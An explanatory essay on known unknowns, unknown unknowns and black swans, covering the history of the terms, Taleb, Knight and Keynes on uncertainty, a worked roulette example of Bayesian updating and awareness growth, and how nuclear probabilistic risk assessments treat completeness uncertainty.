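# Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and black swans: what a model's uncertainty estimate leaves out

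## What the terms mean and where they come from

A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that a person is aware of when making a decision, and an unknown unknown is one that the person is not aware of. Engineers were using both phrases decades before Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a press briefing in 2002. Many writers on risk now use "unknown unknown" as another name for a "black swan", a term that Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, popularised in 2007. Roughly, a black swan is a rare event with enormous consequences that people did not see coming. Both ideas matter to anyone who relies on a model, such as a model of a bank's losses or a reactor's safety, because its margin of error reflects only the uncertainties that its builders thought to include.

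Someone buying an old house knows that she doesn't know how long the boiler will last. This is a known unknown, and she can have the boiler inspected or put some money aside. Suppose there is also a disused mine shaft under the garden, and she has never thought about mines. The shaft is an unknown unknown for her, so she doesn't ask the surveyor about it or budget for it. If a neighbour then mentions that the village once had a coal mine, whether there is a shaft under her garden becomes a known unknown, and she can ask about it.

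These definitions depend on the word "knowledge", which is hard to pin down. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, count a belief as knowledge when it is roughly true and reasonably well justified for the purpose at hand. A watch that runs three minutes slow gives knowledge of the time on most days, but not when a bomb is about to go off. A person can therefore lack knowledge by having no belief on the matter, a false belief, or a true belief held for bad reasons. Faulkner and colleagues also require a known unknown to be in the person's mind at the moment of decision. This seems right for planning, because a buyer who read about the mine years ago and has forgotten it is no better placed than one who never heard of it.

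### From engineering to the Pentagon

The phrase "unknown unknowns" appears in a comment on sociological research as early as 1950, and according to Faulkner and colleagues, engineers knew the distinction in the same decade. By the late 1960s it was in common use in American defence procurement. Lieutenant General William Bunker said in 1968 that developing a complex weapons system raises two kinds of technical problem, the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns. The industry nicknamed the latter "unk-unks".

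Not everyone defined the terms the same way. In 1979 the engineer E. D'Appolonia gave evidence to a public inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia and applied the terms to ground conditions at a site. Known unknowns were conditions that engineers could anticipate from past cases but could not quantify. Unknown unknowns were conditions that neither experience nor theory gave anyone a reason to expect. This definition depends on what a whole profession could have foreseen, so it is much harder to meet than one based on what a single person had in mind.

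In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a version of the idea in the late 1990s from William R. Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two men served on a commission on the threat from ballistic missiles. Rumsfeld used the terms in a speech in 2000, but the famous occasion was the briefing of 12 February 2002, of which CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002) is a rush transcript. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* of the memoir, a reporter asked whether there was any evidence of a link between Saddam Hussein and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interested him, because besides the things we know, and the things we know we don't know, there are "the ones we don't know we don't know".

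The Plain English Campaign, a British pressure group, gave Rumsfeld its "foot in the mouth" award for this remark. The distinction is sound, but it could not answer the reporter's question, because the possibility of undiscovered facts is no more evidence for a link than against one.

Taleb did not originate the pair and never claimed to. Taleb (2007), in *The Black Swan*, mentions it while describing a symposium on risk in Las Vegas that a think tank with Defense Department money had organised. He says the idea had "recently" become prevalent in military circles under the name "unknown unknown", which is wrong by about forty years. On page 272, he makes the connection that others have repeated since: "a black swan is about unknown unknowns." So the book itself supports equating the two, though whether this fits its definition of a black swan is a separate question.

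### Taleb's black swan

In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb defines a Black Swan, which he capitalises, as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The event need not be a disaster. Taleb includes the spread of the internet, and also the failure of a highly expected event to happen.

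Faulkner and colleagues observe that the third attribute limits Black Swans to past events, since an event has to occur before anyone can explain it away. Planners therefore cannot list next year's Black Swans.

The image is much older. The Roman poet Juvenal wrote of a bird as rare as a black swan, and Europeans thought such a bird was impossible until a Dutch party under Willem de Vlamingh found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century. Philosophers use the story to illustrate the problem of induction: no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one disproves it. Taleb is concerned with how large a part exceptional events play in the world, how far they spoil prediction, and how people can make themselves robust to the harmful ones. He asks readers to keep this separate from the logical problem of whether an exception is possible. The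 bird itself lacks his second attribute, since its discovery changed very little for anyone but ornithologists.

Whether an event is a Black Swan also depends on the observer. Taleb says the most severe mistake in reading him is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for all observers. He gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were a Black Swan for the victims but certainly not for the hijackers, who had planned them. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) makes the same point with an event that is a Black Swan for a turkey but a white swan for the butcher.

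In this example, the surprise contributed to the harm. Taleb argues that the attack would not have taken place if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on 10 September, because fighter planes would have circled above the towers and the airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. That goes too far, because it assumes that people who see a danger will act on it. Kutler (2021), in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article for risk managers, lists several catastrophes that followed warnings, including Hurricane Katrina and the financial crisis of 2008. Kutler also quotes the strategist Michele Wucker, who has lost count of the crises that people call black swans despite plentiful warnings. If a black swan is defined as any event that surprises the observer, people who ignored the warnings can also use the label.

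How surprising an event was depends on how specifically one describes it, as well as on who is looking. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are an example. Rumsfeld's memoir calls the nineteen hijackers perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown in America's experience. The risk-services firm Aon, in a report that Kutler describes, says the attack was no black swan because the threat of large-scale terrorism by al-Qaeda was well known. Both can be right, because American officials had considered the possibility of a major attack by al-Qaeda but, on Rumsfeld's account, not that of hijackers flying airliners into the World Trade Center.

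### Grey swans

Aon called the attacks "grey". A grey swan is a rare, extreme event that a suitable model allows for, though other models may not. The *Glossary* of Taleb's 2007 book gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples, and adds that nobody can work out their properties completely or calculate them precisely. Once people know that the stock market can crash, as it did in 1987, the next crash is not a Black Swan, even though knowing this doesn't tell them when it will come or how deep it will be.

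Whether an event is a grey swan also depends on the observer's model. The pound moved violently in 2016 when the result of the referendum on leaving the European Union came out. Taleb treats that move as a grey swan for anyone whose model has fat tails, meaning that it makes extreme values far more likely than the bell curve does. The same move would have been a black swan for an analyst who relied on the bell curve.

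Taleb uses "Black Swan" inconsistently. In the glossary he describes grey swans as Black Swans "that we can somewhat take into account", but in the main text he says that a crash one knows to be possible is not a Black Swan. The second usage is more useful because it separates events that a planner could put into a model from those the planner could not.

### Risk, uncertainty and chance

Economists had a distinction of this kind long before Taleb. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people can determine numerical probabilities and "uncertainty" for those in which they cannot. The finance professor Andrew Lo, whom Kutler quotes, gives roulette and lotteries as examples of risk, and surviving a nuclear war with Russia as an example of uncertainty. Lo calls such uncertainties "unknown unknowns", but a nuclear war is a known unknown, because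 people can name the danger even if they have no idea of the odds. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), a guest post on emerging markets, similarly defines known unknowns as risks with a known probability distribution. It treats everything completely unpredictable as an unknown unknown, and therefore as a black swan that cannot be insured against. That leaves no category for a danger that people can describe but cannot put a number on.

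Taleb calls Knight's distinction artificial because, he argues, computable risks hardly exist outside casinos. Even at a Las Vegas casino, he found, the four largest losses suffered or narrowly avoided all lay outside the gambling models. A tiger maimed the star of the main show, which cost about $100 million. An injured contractor tried to dynamite the building. An employee hid tax forms in boxes under his desk for years, and the owner dipped into the casino's funds to ransom a kidnapped daughter. Taleb roughly estimates that these losses, actual and potential, were close to a thousand times the modelled ones. That ratio deserves little weight because it comes from one casino and includes losses that never happened. The example still shows what a model can leave out, but a risk missing from a model is not necessarily one that nobody imagined. The casino had even considered that the tiger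 might jump into the crowd.

Risk analysts also distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, dice, is uncertainty that an analyst treats as chance variation, which more knowledge would not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge could reduce it. Uncertainty about where the ball will land on a fair roulette wheel is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the wheel is fair is epistemic, and a long record of spins would help reduce it. A gambler who has thought about both has two known unknowns, so Rumsfeld's known unknowns can be of either kind. An unknown unknown always involves epistemic uncertainty, because being unaware of something, even of a source of pure chance, is a lack of knowledge. Taleb treats almost all uncertainty as epistemic. The *Glossary* defines randomness as incomplete information,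 and treats such ignorance as indistinguishable in practice from true physical randomness.

The same contrast, between what we know and how the world is, underlies a dispute over John Maynard Keynes. In 1937 Keynes wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather only moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of private wealth-holders in 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for these: "We simply do not know." Faulkner and colleagues point out that little in his examples is unimaginable. War breaks out or it doesn't, and copper will have some price. Only the weather and, more clearly, the position of wealth-holders leave much room for outcomes nobody has thought of.

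Some economists argue that Taleb and Knight mean the same thing by uncertainty and that Keynes meant something else. On this reading, Taleb and Knight mean that people lack the information they would need to work out the odds, whereas Keynes saw uncertainty as a feature of the world, because the future does not exist yet and no amount of study in the present could uncover its probabilities. This matters for policy because money spent looking for the odds may be well spent in the first case but must be wasted in the second.

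This argument looks right about Taleb. He says nearly as much in his glossary, and he objects to Knight because computable risk is rare, which doesn't challenge Knight's idea of uncertainty. The argument is less secure about Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes had defined probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies, which Faulkner and colleagues class as an epistemic theory, but the 1937 passage can be read either way.

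### Is a black swan an unknown unknown?

The two terms do not correspond exactly, despite the sentence on page 272. An unknown unknown is a gap in somebody's knowledge, and a black swan is an event. Most gaps never produce an event of any size; the mine shaft, for example, may stay shut for another century. A black swan can also occur without a gap of this kind. Faulkner and colleagues argue that a person may know that a question is open and still leave the true answer off the list of possibilities. *The Black Swan* allows that some Black Swans arise because people underestimate how heavy the extremes of a distribution are, which is an error about a quantity already in their model.

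People agree less about whether these distinctions help a planner. Taleb thinks they do, because people who accept that they cannot predict such events will stop trying and work on surviving them instead. Alla Gil, who runs the risk advisory firm Straterix, told Kutler that the name doesn't matter so long as the organisation can adapt quickly when such an event happens. Michael Mainelli of the consultancy Z/Yen doubts that analysis is the problem. He says forecasters had classified pandemics correctly, but the people in a position to act ignored them. We can test these views against actual cases by asking whether the event that surprised people was an unknown unknown to those in charge or only missing from their model, and whether knowing the difference beforehand would have helped them.

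## A roulette player who has never heard of the double zero

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36. An American wheel has a 38th, marked 00. Faulkner and colleagues imagine a player who knows only the European game and sits down at an American wheel. She knows that she doesn't know where the ball will land, so the result of the next spin is a known unknown for her, but she doesn't consider 00 as a possible result. A real player would soon notice the extra pocket, but the example is useful because we can calculate exactly what her mistake costs.

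Suppose the player bets $1 on number 17, which pays 35 to 1 with or without a double zero on the wheel. She believes her chance of winning is 1 in 37, so she calculates an expected loss of 2.70% of her stake. Her actual chance is 1 in 38, and her expected loss is 5.26%. The double zero, which her model leaves out, has a probability of only 2.63% but almost doubles her expected loss.

Her losses are unlikely to alert her. Over 1,000 such bets she expects to lose about $27, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about $185. The correct figures are $53 and $182. Leaving out the double zero makes her expected loss about $26 too low without widening the range of her forecast, and the error is small compared with the variation due to luck. She would have to place about 200,000 bets before the extra loss equalled two standard deviations.

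### Six places for an outcome

Faulkner and colleagues ask whether an outcome is actually possible, whether a person has imagined it and, if she has, whether she considers it possible. The answers give six combinations, and the double zero can fall into any of them, depending on the wheel and the player.

| | Genuinely possible (the wheel is American) | Not genuinely possible (the wheel is European) |
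|---|---|---|
| **Imagined and regarded as possible** | 00, for a player who knows that the wheel is American | 00, for a player who mistakes the wheel for an American one |
| **Imagined and regarded as impossible** | 00, for a player who knows both games but mistakes the wheel for a European one | 00, for an experienced player who knows that the wheel is European |
| **Not imagined** | 00, for a player who has never heard of it | 00, for a player who has never heard of it |

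The top row holds the listed possibilities, which are the outcomes a person has thought of and regards as possible. Faulkner and colleagues call them the "subjective space of possibilities", and conventional decision theory deals only with these. The list may include impossible outcomes, which wastes some effort, or omit possible ones.

Taleb's first attribute of a black swan is that it lies outside "regular expectations". He doesn't define the phrase, but Faulkner and colleagues take it to mean that the outcome was genuinely possible and missing from the person's list. Two cells of the table fit this description: outcomes she never imagined, and outcomes she imagined but wrongly dismissed. A player who knows both games but mistakes the wheel for a European one will be as surprised by 00 as someone who has never heard of it. A player who is sure that 12 cannot come up again because it has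 just come up three times will be just as surprised if it does. None of these surprises is a full Black Swan unless the stake is large enough to ruin somebody.

A black swan can therefore arise inside a known unknown, such as the result of the spin. The number of pockets on the wheel is also an unknown unknown, because a player who has never heard of 00 has never wondered about it. Whether the surprise belongs to a known or an unknown unknown depends on whether the question is where the ball will land or how many pockets the wheel has. People who argue over the label may be thinking of different questions.

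The player who knows both games has a false belief about the wheel. Di Baldassarre, Brandimarte and Beven (2016), in *Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in the study of dynamic human-water systems*, list such wrong assumptions separately from known and unknown unknowns, as things we think we know but don't. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. This player can check her assumption by asking the croupier which wheel it is, but someone who has never heard of 00 has no reason to ask. Di Baldassarre and colleagues hope that better understanding will help with wrong assumptions and known unknowns. For unknown unknowns, they recommend starting from what would hurt a community and how things could fail, and relying less on quantitative prediction.

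Europeans had dismissed the idea of black swans before finding them in Australia, since the bird was already a byword for the impossible. According to Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, a Dutch skipper named Antony Caen reported black swans in 1636, but people at home were sceptical until de Vlamingh brought back specimens more than sixty years later.

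Santoli and Siebenbrunner define a black swan as an event that the observer cannot imagine, which excludes the bird. They also offer a proof that such events must occur. It assumes that some event occurs that is so large the observer cannot imagine a larger one, and that for every event that occurs, a larger one also occurs. These assumptions imply that something unimaginable happens, but neither is convincing. The first requires a limit to the size of event the observer can imagine, and the second requires events to keep getting larger without limit. People can easily imagine the end of the world, and the roulette player fails to imagine one small pocket, so what people can imagine doesn't seem to depend on size.

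Even a complete list of outcomes does not guarantee good probabilities. A player who knows all 38 results may never have considered that the table might be tilted, which would favour some numbers. Faulkner and colleagues treat such unknown influences as a separate kind of uncertainty. In Keynes's example of a European war, the list is complete, but people may still be unaware of much that affects whether war breaks out.

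### Zero stays at zero

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divides the product by the overall probability of the evidence. If the prior is zero, the product is zero whatever the evidence.

A player who is certain that the wheel is European gives a double zero a probability of zero, and no number of hints from the croupier will change it. If the ball then lands in the 00 pocket, Bayes' rule would have her divide zero by zero. A player who has never heard of 00 has not assigned it any probability, even zero. But she has divided all her probability among 37 results, at 1/37 each, so none is left for any other result.

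The obvious precaution is to hold something back. Suppose a player gives a 1% chance to the wheel having an extra pocket that comes up, on average, once in 38 spins. She then watches 100 spins without seeing it. If the pocket exists, the chance of such a run is 37/38 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 6.9%. If it doesn't exist, the run is certain. Bayes' rule gives

(0.01 × 0.069) ÷ (0.01 × 0.069 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0007,

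so her 1% has shrunk to about 0.07%. She has reasoned correctly and is now almost sure of something false, which will happen to about one player in fourteen who watches 100 spins of an American wheel. But because her probability never reaches zero, a single appearance of the extra pocket is enough to take it to 100%. The precaution has cost her almost nothing.

### Something not on the list

The player can set aside 1% for an extra pocket only if she has thought of an extra pocket. If she hasn't, the most she can do is set aside some probability for "something not on the list", which philosophers call a catch-all. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces a 1962 discussion in which the statistician G. A. Barnard argued for including one. Probabilities add up to one only if the list covers every possibility, and Barnard did not believe anyone could list all the hypotheses that might explain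 a set of data.

Many philosophers, including Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) in *New theory about old evidence*, object that a catch-all has no content from which to compute a likelihood. The calculation above had to assume that the extra pocket comes up once in 38 spins. If the unlisted result comes up once in 1,000 spins instead, 100 spins without it reduce the player's 1% probability for the catch-all only to 0.91%. If it comes up once in ten, the same 100 spins reduce the 1% to about one in four million. "Something else" is compatible with all of these rates, so without a further assumption she cannot say how much her observations have changed the catch-all's probability.

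The fullest reply is de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), which argues that we can know something about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories is wondering whether a wrapped book is a novel, a collection of poems or something else. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the best guess. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories have proved false has good reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has formulated yet. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses are often just as hard to assess as a catch-all. For example, a layperson who hears that the candidates are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "other" understands none of the three.

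This refutes the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasoned probability. A record of incomplete lists is evidence that the current list is incomplete, and statistical methods can estimate the chance of an event that nobody has yet seen, which testers of automated vehicles need to do. De Canson's examples are less useful to someone who must act on the answer. The gambler who learns that casinos often vary their rules should raise the probability she gives her catch-all, but she still cannot work out her expected loss, because that depends on what the variation is and whom it favours.

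Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid false precision by giving the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single number. When somebody formulates a new theory, they split the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and leave the relative probabilities of the existing theories alone. Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that a person's beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis as data accumulate, provided that the hypothesis had some probability at the start. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses this guarantee, and repairs the scheme to recover a version of it.

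### When the player learns about the pocket

Economists have approached the problem from the other end, by asking how beliefs should change once a person becomes aware of something new. Bayes' rule does not cover this, because it applies to possibilities that were on the list all along. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two of the old outcomes A and B,

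P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B).

The player thought that 17 and 23 were equally likely, and under this rule she should still think so after hearing about 00. If she gives the new pocket a probability *q*, each of the old numbers gets (1 − *q*)/37. With *q* at 1/38, each falls from 2.70% to 2.63%, which is correct. But the rule also allows a *q* of 10%, which would leave each old number with 2.43%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow the choice. The roulette player can find *q* by counting the pockets, but an engineer who has just learned of a new way for a reactor to fail has nothing comparable to count.

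Becoming aware of a new possibility can also change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner, supposedly working late, enter his best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to mere friendship, although he was aware of both possibilities from the start. Steele and Stefánsson also give the example of physicists, who changed their relative confidence in long-considered claims about the speed of light when they became aware of special relativity and accepted it.

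The same can happen in roulette. Both zeros on an American wheel are green, and an inattentive player might record each as "zero". Her records would show zero coming up about twice as often as 17, and she would bet accordingly. When she learns that there are two green pockets, she should treat zero as equally likely as 17 instead of twice as likely.

A defender of the rule can answer that what the player called "zero" was really "green", so her old and new beliefs are about different things. Steele and Stefánsson consider a reply of this kind and find it ad hoc. It is somewhat plausible for the green pockets, where the player could relabel her notes. But if we say that any belief a discovery disturbs was really a different belief, the rule can never fail, and it gives no guidance on which beliefs to keep.

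Another defence splits the episode in two. The person first adds the new possibility with all the ratios intact, then revises those ratios through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He argues that philosophers need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how belief should extend to the new ones.

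Other authors have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025) considers a person who is slightly unsure of her original probabilities and may discard them altogether when she becomes aware of something new. This is probably closer to what a sensible gambler does, since someone who finds she has misunderstood the wheel might well wonder what else she has misunderstood about the game.

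For a planner, the main limit of these theories is that they apply only after someone has made the discovery. They explain how to revise a set of beliefs, not how to prepare for the surprise. Karni and Vierø (2016) address the earlier stage by modelling people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. The model uses these people's choices to infer the probability they assign to making a discovery and the value they place on whatever they may find. It therefore describes their caution without showing how cautious they should be.

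### Is the missing pocket a matter of epistemic uncertainty?

A player's uncertainty about the wheel itself is epistemic, unlike her uncertainty about the spin of a fair wheel. If she suspects that the wheel is biased but doesn't know by how much, she has parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a model. If she doesn't know whether the wheel is European or American, she has model-form uncertainty, which concerns which of several models is right. She can include this uncertainty in her calculation by averaging over the two models, and if she considers them equally likely, her expected loss is 3.98%. A player who has never heard of the double zero also has epistemic uncertainty, but her calculation includes none of it.

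Engineering calculations have the same limit. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. The strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve. The probability of failure is then 0.27%. But engineers estimate these means and standard deviations from limited data, so Li and colleagues replace the single figure with a range or a distribution. If the mean strength could be anywhere between 45 and 55, for example, the probability of failure lies between about 0.06% and 1.0%. This range reflects what the engineers don't know about the mean strength, but it doesn't account for the ground giving way under the structure, because the model includes only one way to fail.

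Fauriat (2026) argues more generally in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever lies outside a model's specification "does not appear at all" and does not widen the error bars. The roulette player's forecast supports this, since its range was about the right width but in the wrong place.

"Epistemic uncertainty" has a broad and a narrow sense, which is part of the difficulty. *Opportunities for Hybrid Modeling Approaches in Energy Systems optimization* (2025) defines the broad sense as the systematic gap between a model's predictions and the real world, and the narrow sense, common among energy planners, as ignorance of the values of uncertain parameters. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how machine learning and physics use the term, finds that machine-learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. The double zero missing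 from the player's model is epistemic uncertainty in the broad sense, but a calculation of the narrow kind will miss it. When the term appears beside a number, the narrow sense is the better assumption.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives an influential definition: an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. This works well for uncertainties that the modeller has noticed. Lecture slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, give the example of a crack spreading through a weld, which depends on local conditions such as the copper content. The uncertainty is aleatory for an analyst studying welds picked at random, because those conditions vary by chance, but epistemic for an analyst studying one particular weld, because an inspection could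 in principle establish them.

The definition fails for gaps that the modeller has not noticed. The roulette player foresees no possibility of reducing her uncertainty about a 38th pocket, because it has never occurred to her that there might be one. Taken literally, the definition would make her ignorance aleatory, like the randomness of the spin, even though she could remove it by looking at the wheel. It is more charitable to read Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen as offering a way to sort uncertainties that the modeller has already identified. A gap then has neither label until someone notices it, when it becomes epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) supports this reading, since it holds that the distinction is clear only within a model.

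Fauriat concludes that two categories are not enough. His third is "ontological" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model has the right variables and categories in the first place. No calculation inside the model can measure it, he argues, and a larger model built for the purpose would have boundaries of its own. What remains is a set of habits, such as having outsiders attack the model, or holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and tries to explain why. (Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the prose of his article, working from an argument that he had developed earlier.)

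The argument is right about calculation, but Fauriat goes too far when he calls this uncertainty "structurally invisible" to analysis within the model. When the ball lands in a pocket to which the model gave no chance, anyone can see that the model has failed. But that result may come late, and when the stakes are higher it may be the very disaster that the model was supposed to prevent. Fauriat's category is also very wide. He treats model-form uncertainty as another name for it, which groups a player hesitating between two known wheels with a player who knows of only one. Only the first can average her models, so a planner would want to keep the two cases apart.

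The third category, ontological uncertainty, has not become standard. Li and colleagues use only aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, as does the review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026). Two categories can be enough because an unnoticed gap is still a lack of knowledge, and so counts as epistemic. The word "ontological" is useful as a reminder that more data of the same sort may not help, and that somebody may have to look at the wheel instead of recording more spins. Nuclear engineers get much the same benefit with two categories by treating whatever a model omits as a type of epistemic uncertainty called completeness uncertainty.

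## Nuclear risk assessment: dealing with what the model omits

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate one plant's risk by counting them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and adds up their estimated frequencies. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer. The method's first full application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Because the result depends on which sequences are listed, nuclear engineers have had to think for decades about what the list might leave out.

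### How a PRA works

Analysts start from initiating events, disturbances such as a broken pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Some sequences end with the reactor safely cooled, and others end in core damage, where the fuel has overheated enough to release radioactive material that would endanger the public if it escaped. The probabilities at the branches come from fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken components and human errors that could cause it.

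Take an illustrative plant, with invented figures, that loses grid power once in 20 years on average and has two diesel generators for emergencies. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing when the operators need it. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.04% of the time. But bad fuel or a maintenance error could disable both at once, and the analysts allow another 0.16% for such shared causes, which brings the total to 0.2%. If there is then a 10% chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats, the frequency of this sequence is

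0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 per year. The sum over all the sequences that end in core damage is the core damage frequency. Suppose that the plant's other sequences add as much again, so that its core damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year.

A real PRA has thousands of sequences, and working through them systematically can correct what experts believe. The Reactor Safety Study found, contrary to the prevailing view, that a small broken pipe could contribute more to the risk than the large break that engineers had designed plants to withstand. It also showed how much the risk depended on human error and on single causes that disable several components. But a PRA can only combine events and failures that analysts have put into it.

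### Three kinds of epistemic uncertainty

The branches of an event tree represent aleatory uncertainty, such as whether a generator starts on a given night. Uncertainty about whether the tree itself is right is epistemic. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the current revision of the NRC manual NUREG-1855, divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

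The division is older than the manual. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) credits it to W. E. Vesely and D. M. Rasmuson, who wrote *Uncertainties in Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Analyses* (1984). Rasmuson is easy to confuse with Norman Rasmussen, who directed the Reactor Safety Study.

To deal with parameter uncertainty, analysts give each number in the model, such as the 2% failure rate, a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. They have to be careful when one number applies to several components. Suppose the two generators are identical, and engineers think their failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The average is 2%, and squaring it gives the 0.04% chance that both fail independently. But both generators have the same true rate, so the correct figure is the average of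 0.01% and 0.09%, which is 0.05%.

One source of model-form uncertainty, which Drouin and colleagues call model uncertainty, is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after losing cooling. Analysts usually choose one model and check how much the result would change under another. They may skip this check if there is a "consensus model", which experts have published, reviewed and widely adopted. This saves work, but a consensus model can still be wrong.

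Drouin and colleagues divide completeness uncertainty into contributors that analysts know about but have not modelled and contributors that they have not recognised. Bensi and colleagues call these known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Known omissions include earthquakes, if the plant has no earthquake model, and accidents during shutdown, if the PRA covers only full power. However, Drouin and colleagues also list as known omissions mechanisms left out because "their potential existence has not been recognized", which by their own definition are unknown. Their examples of such mechanisms are ageing and organisational factors, which engineers do recognise but have no agreed way to model.

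Of the three, only parameter uncertainty routinely appears in the range that a PRA reports. Siu and colleagues give the example of a core damage frequency that the analyst is 90% sure lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. Wide as it is, this range does not account for any accident sequence missing from the model.

### Omissions that analysts know about

NUREG-1855 sets out seven stages, A to G, for an operator who uses a PRA to support a request for NRC approval, usually of a change to a plant. In Stage B, the operator compares what the PRA covers with what the decision requires. If something is missing, the operator can add it to the model or narrow the request until the omission no longer matters. If the PRA has no fire model, for example, the operator could exclude from the proposed change all equipment that protects the plant against fire. An operator who does neither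 must show in Stage C that the omission is too small to affect the decision. Stages D and E deal with parameter and model uncertainty.

Some omissions need no calculation, since an avalanche cannot strike a plant in the middle of a desert. For others the operator can use a bounding analysis, which works out the most that an omitted contributor could add. Suppose the illustrative plant's PRA leaves out a river flood. Engineers are confident that the flood comes no more than once in 10,000 years and has at most a 10% chance of causing core damage. It therefore adds at most

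1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year,

and the plant's core damage frequency, with the flood included, is at most 3 in 100,000. If the decision depends on whether the total is below 1 in 10,000, the flood cannot change the answer, and nobody needs to model it in detail.

The flood is still too large to drop from the analysis. Drouin and colleagues allow an operator to drop an external hazard if a demonstrably conservative estimate puts its core damage frequency below 1 in a million per year, or if the hazard the plant was designed to withstand occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a 10% chance of damaging the core when it does. The illustrative flood meets neither condition. If it could affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling such floods, the operator must build the model or change the request.

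A bounding analysis can be no more reliable than its choice of worst case, which Drouin and colleagues define as the worst credible outcome among those that are known. A smaller flood that came once in 100 years and had a 0.1% chance of causing core damage would add another 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage, and they warn operators to check for this. They also describe an analysis of pipe breaks that considers only those between 8 and 24 inches, which would not be a true bound because a smaller or larger break could be worse. An analysis meant to bound a known omission can therefore leave out something unknown.

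Operators often use a PRA to estimate how much a proposed change would add to the risk. Omissions matter less here, because an omitted danger cancels out of the comparison unless the change affects it. For example, analysts may ignore objects thrown by tornadoes because the plant has barriers against them, but this stops being safe when workers move a barrier.

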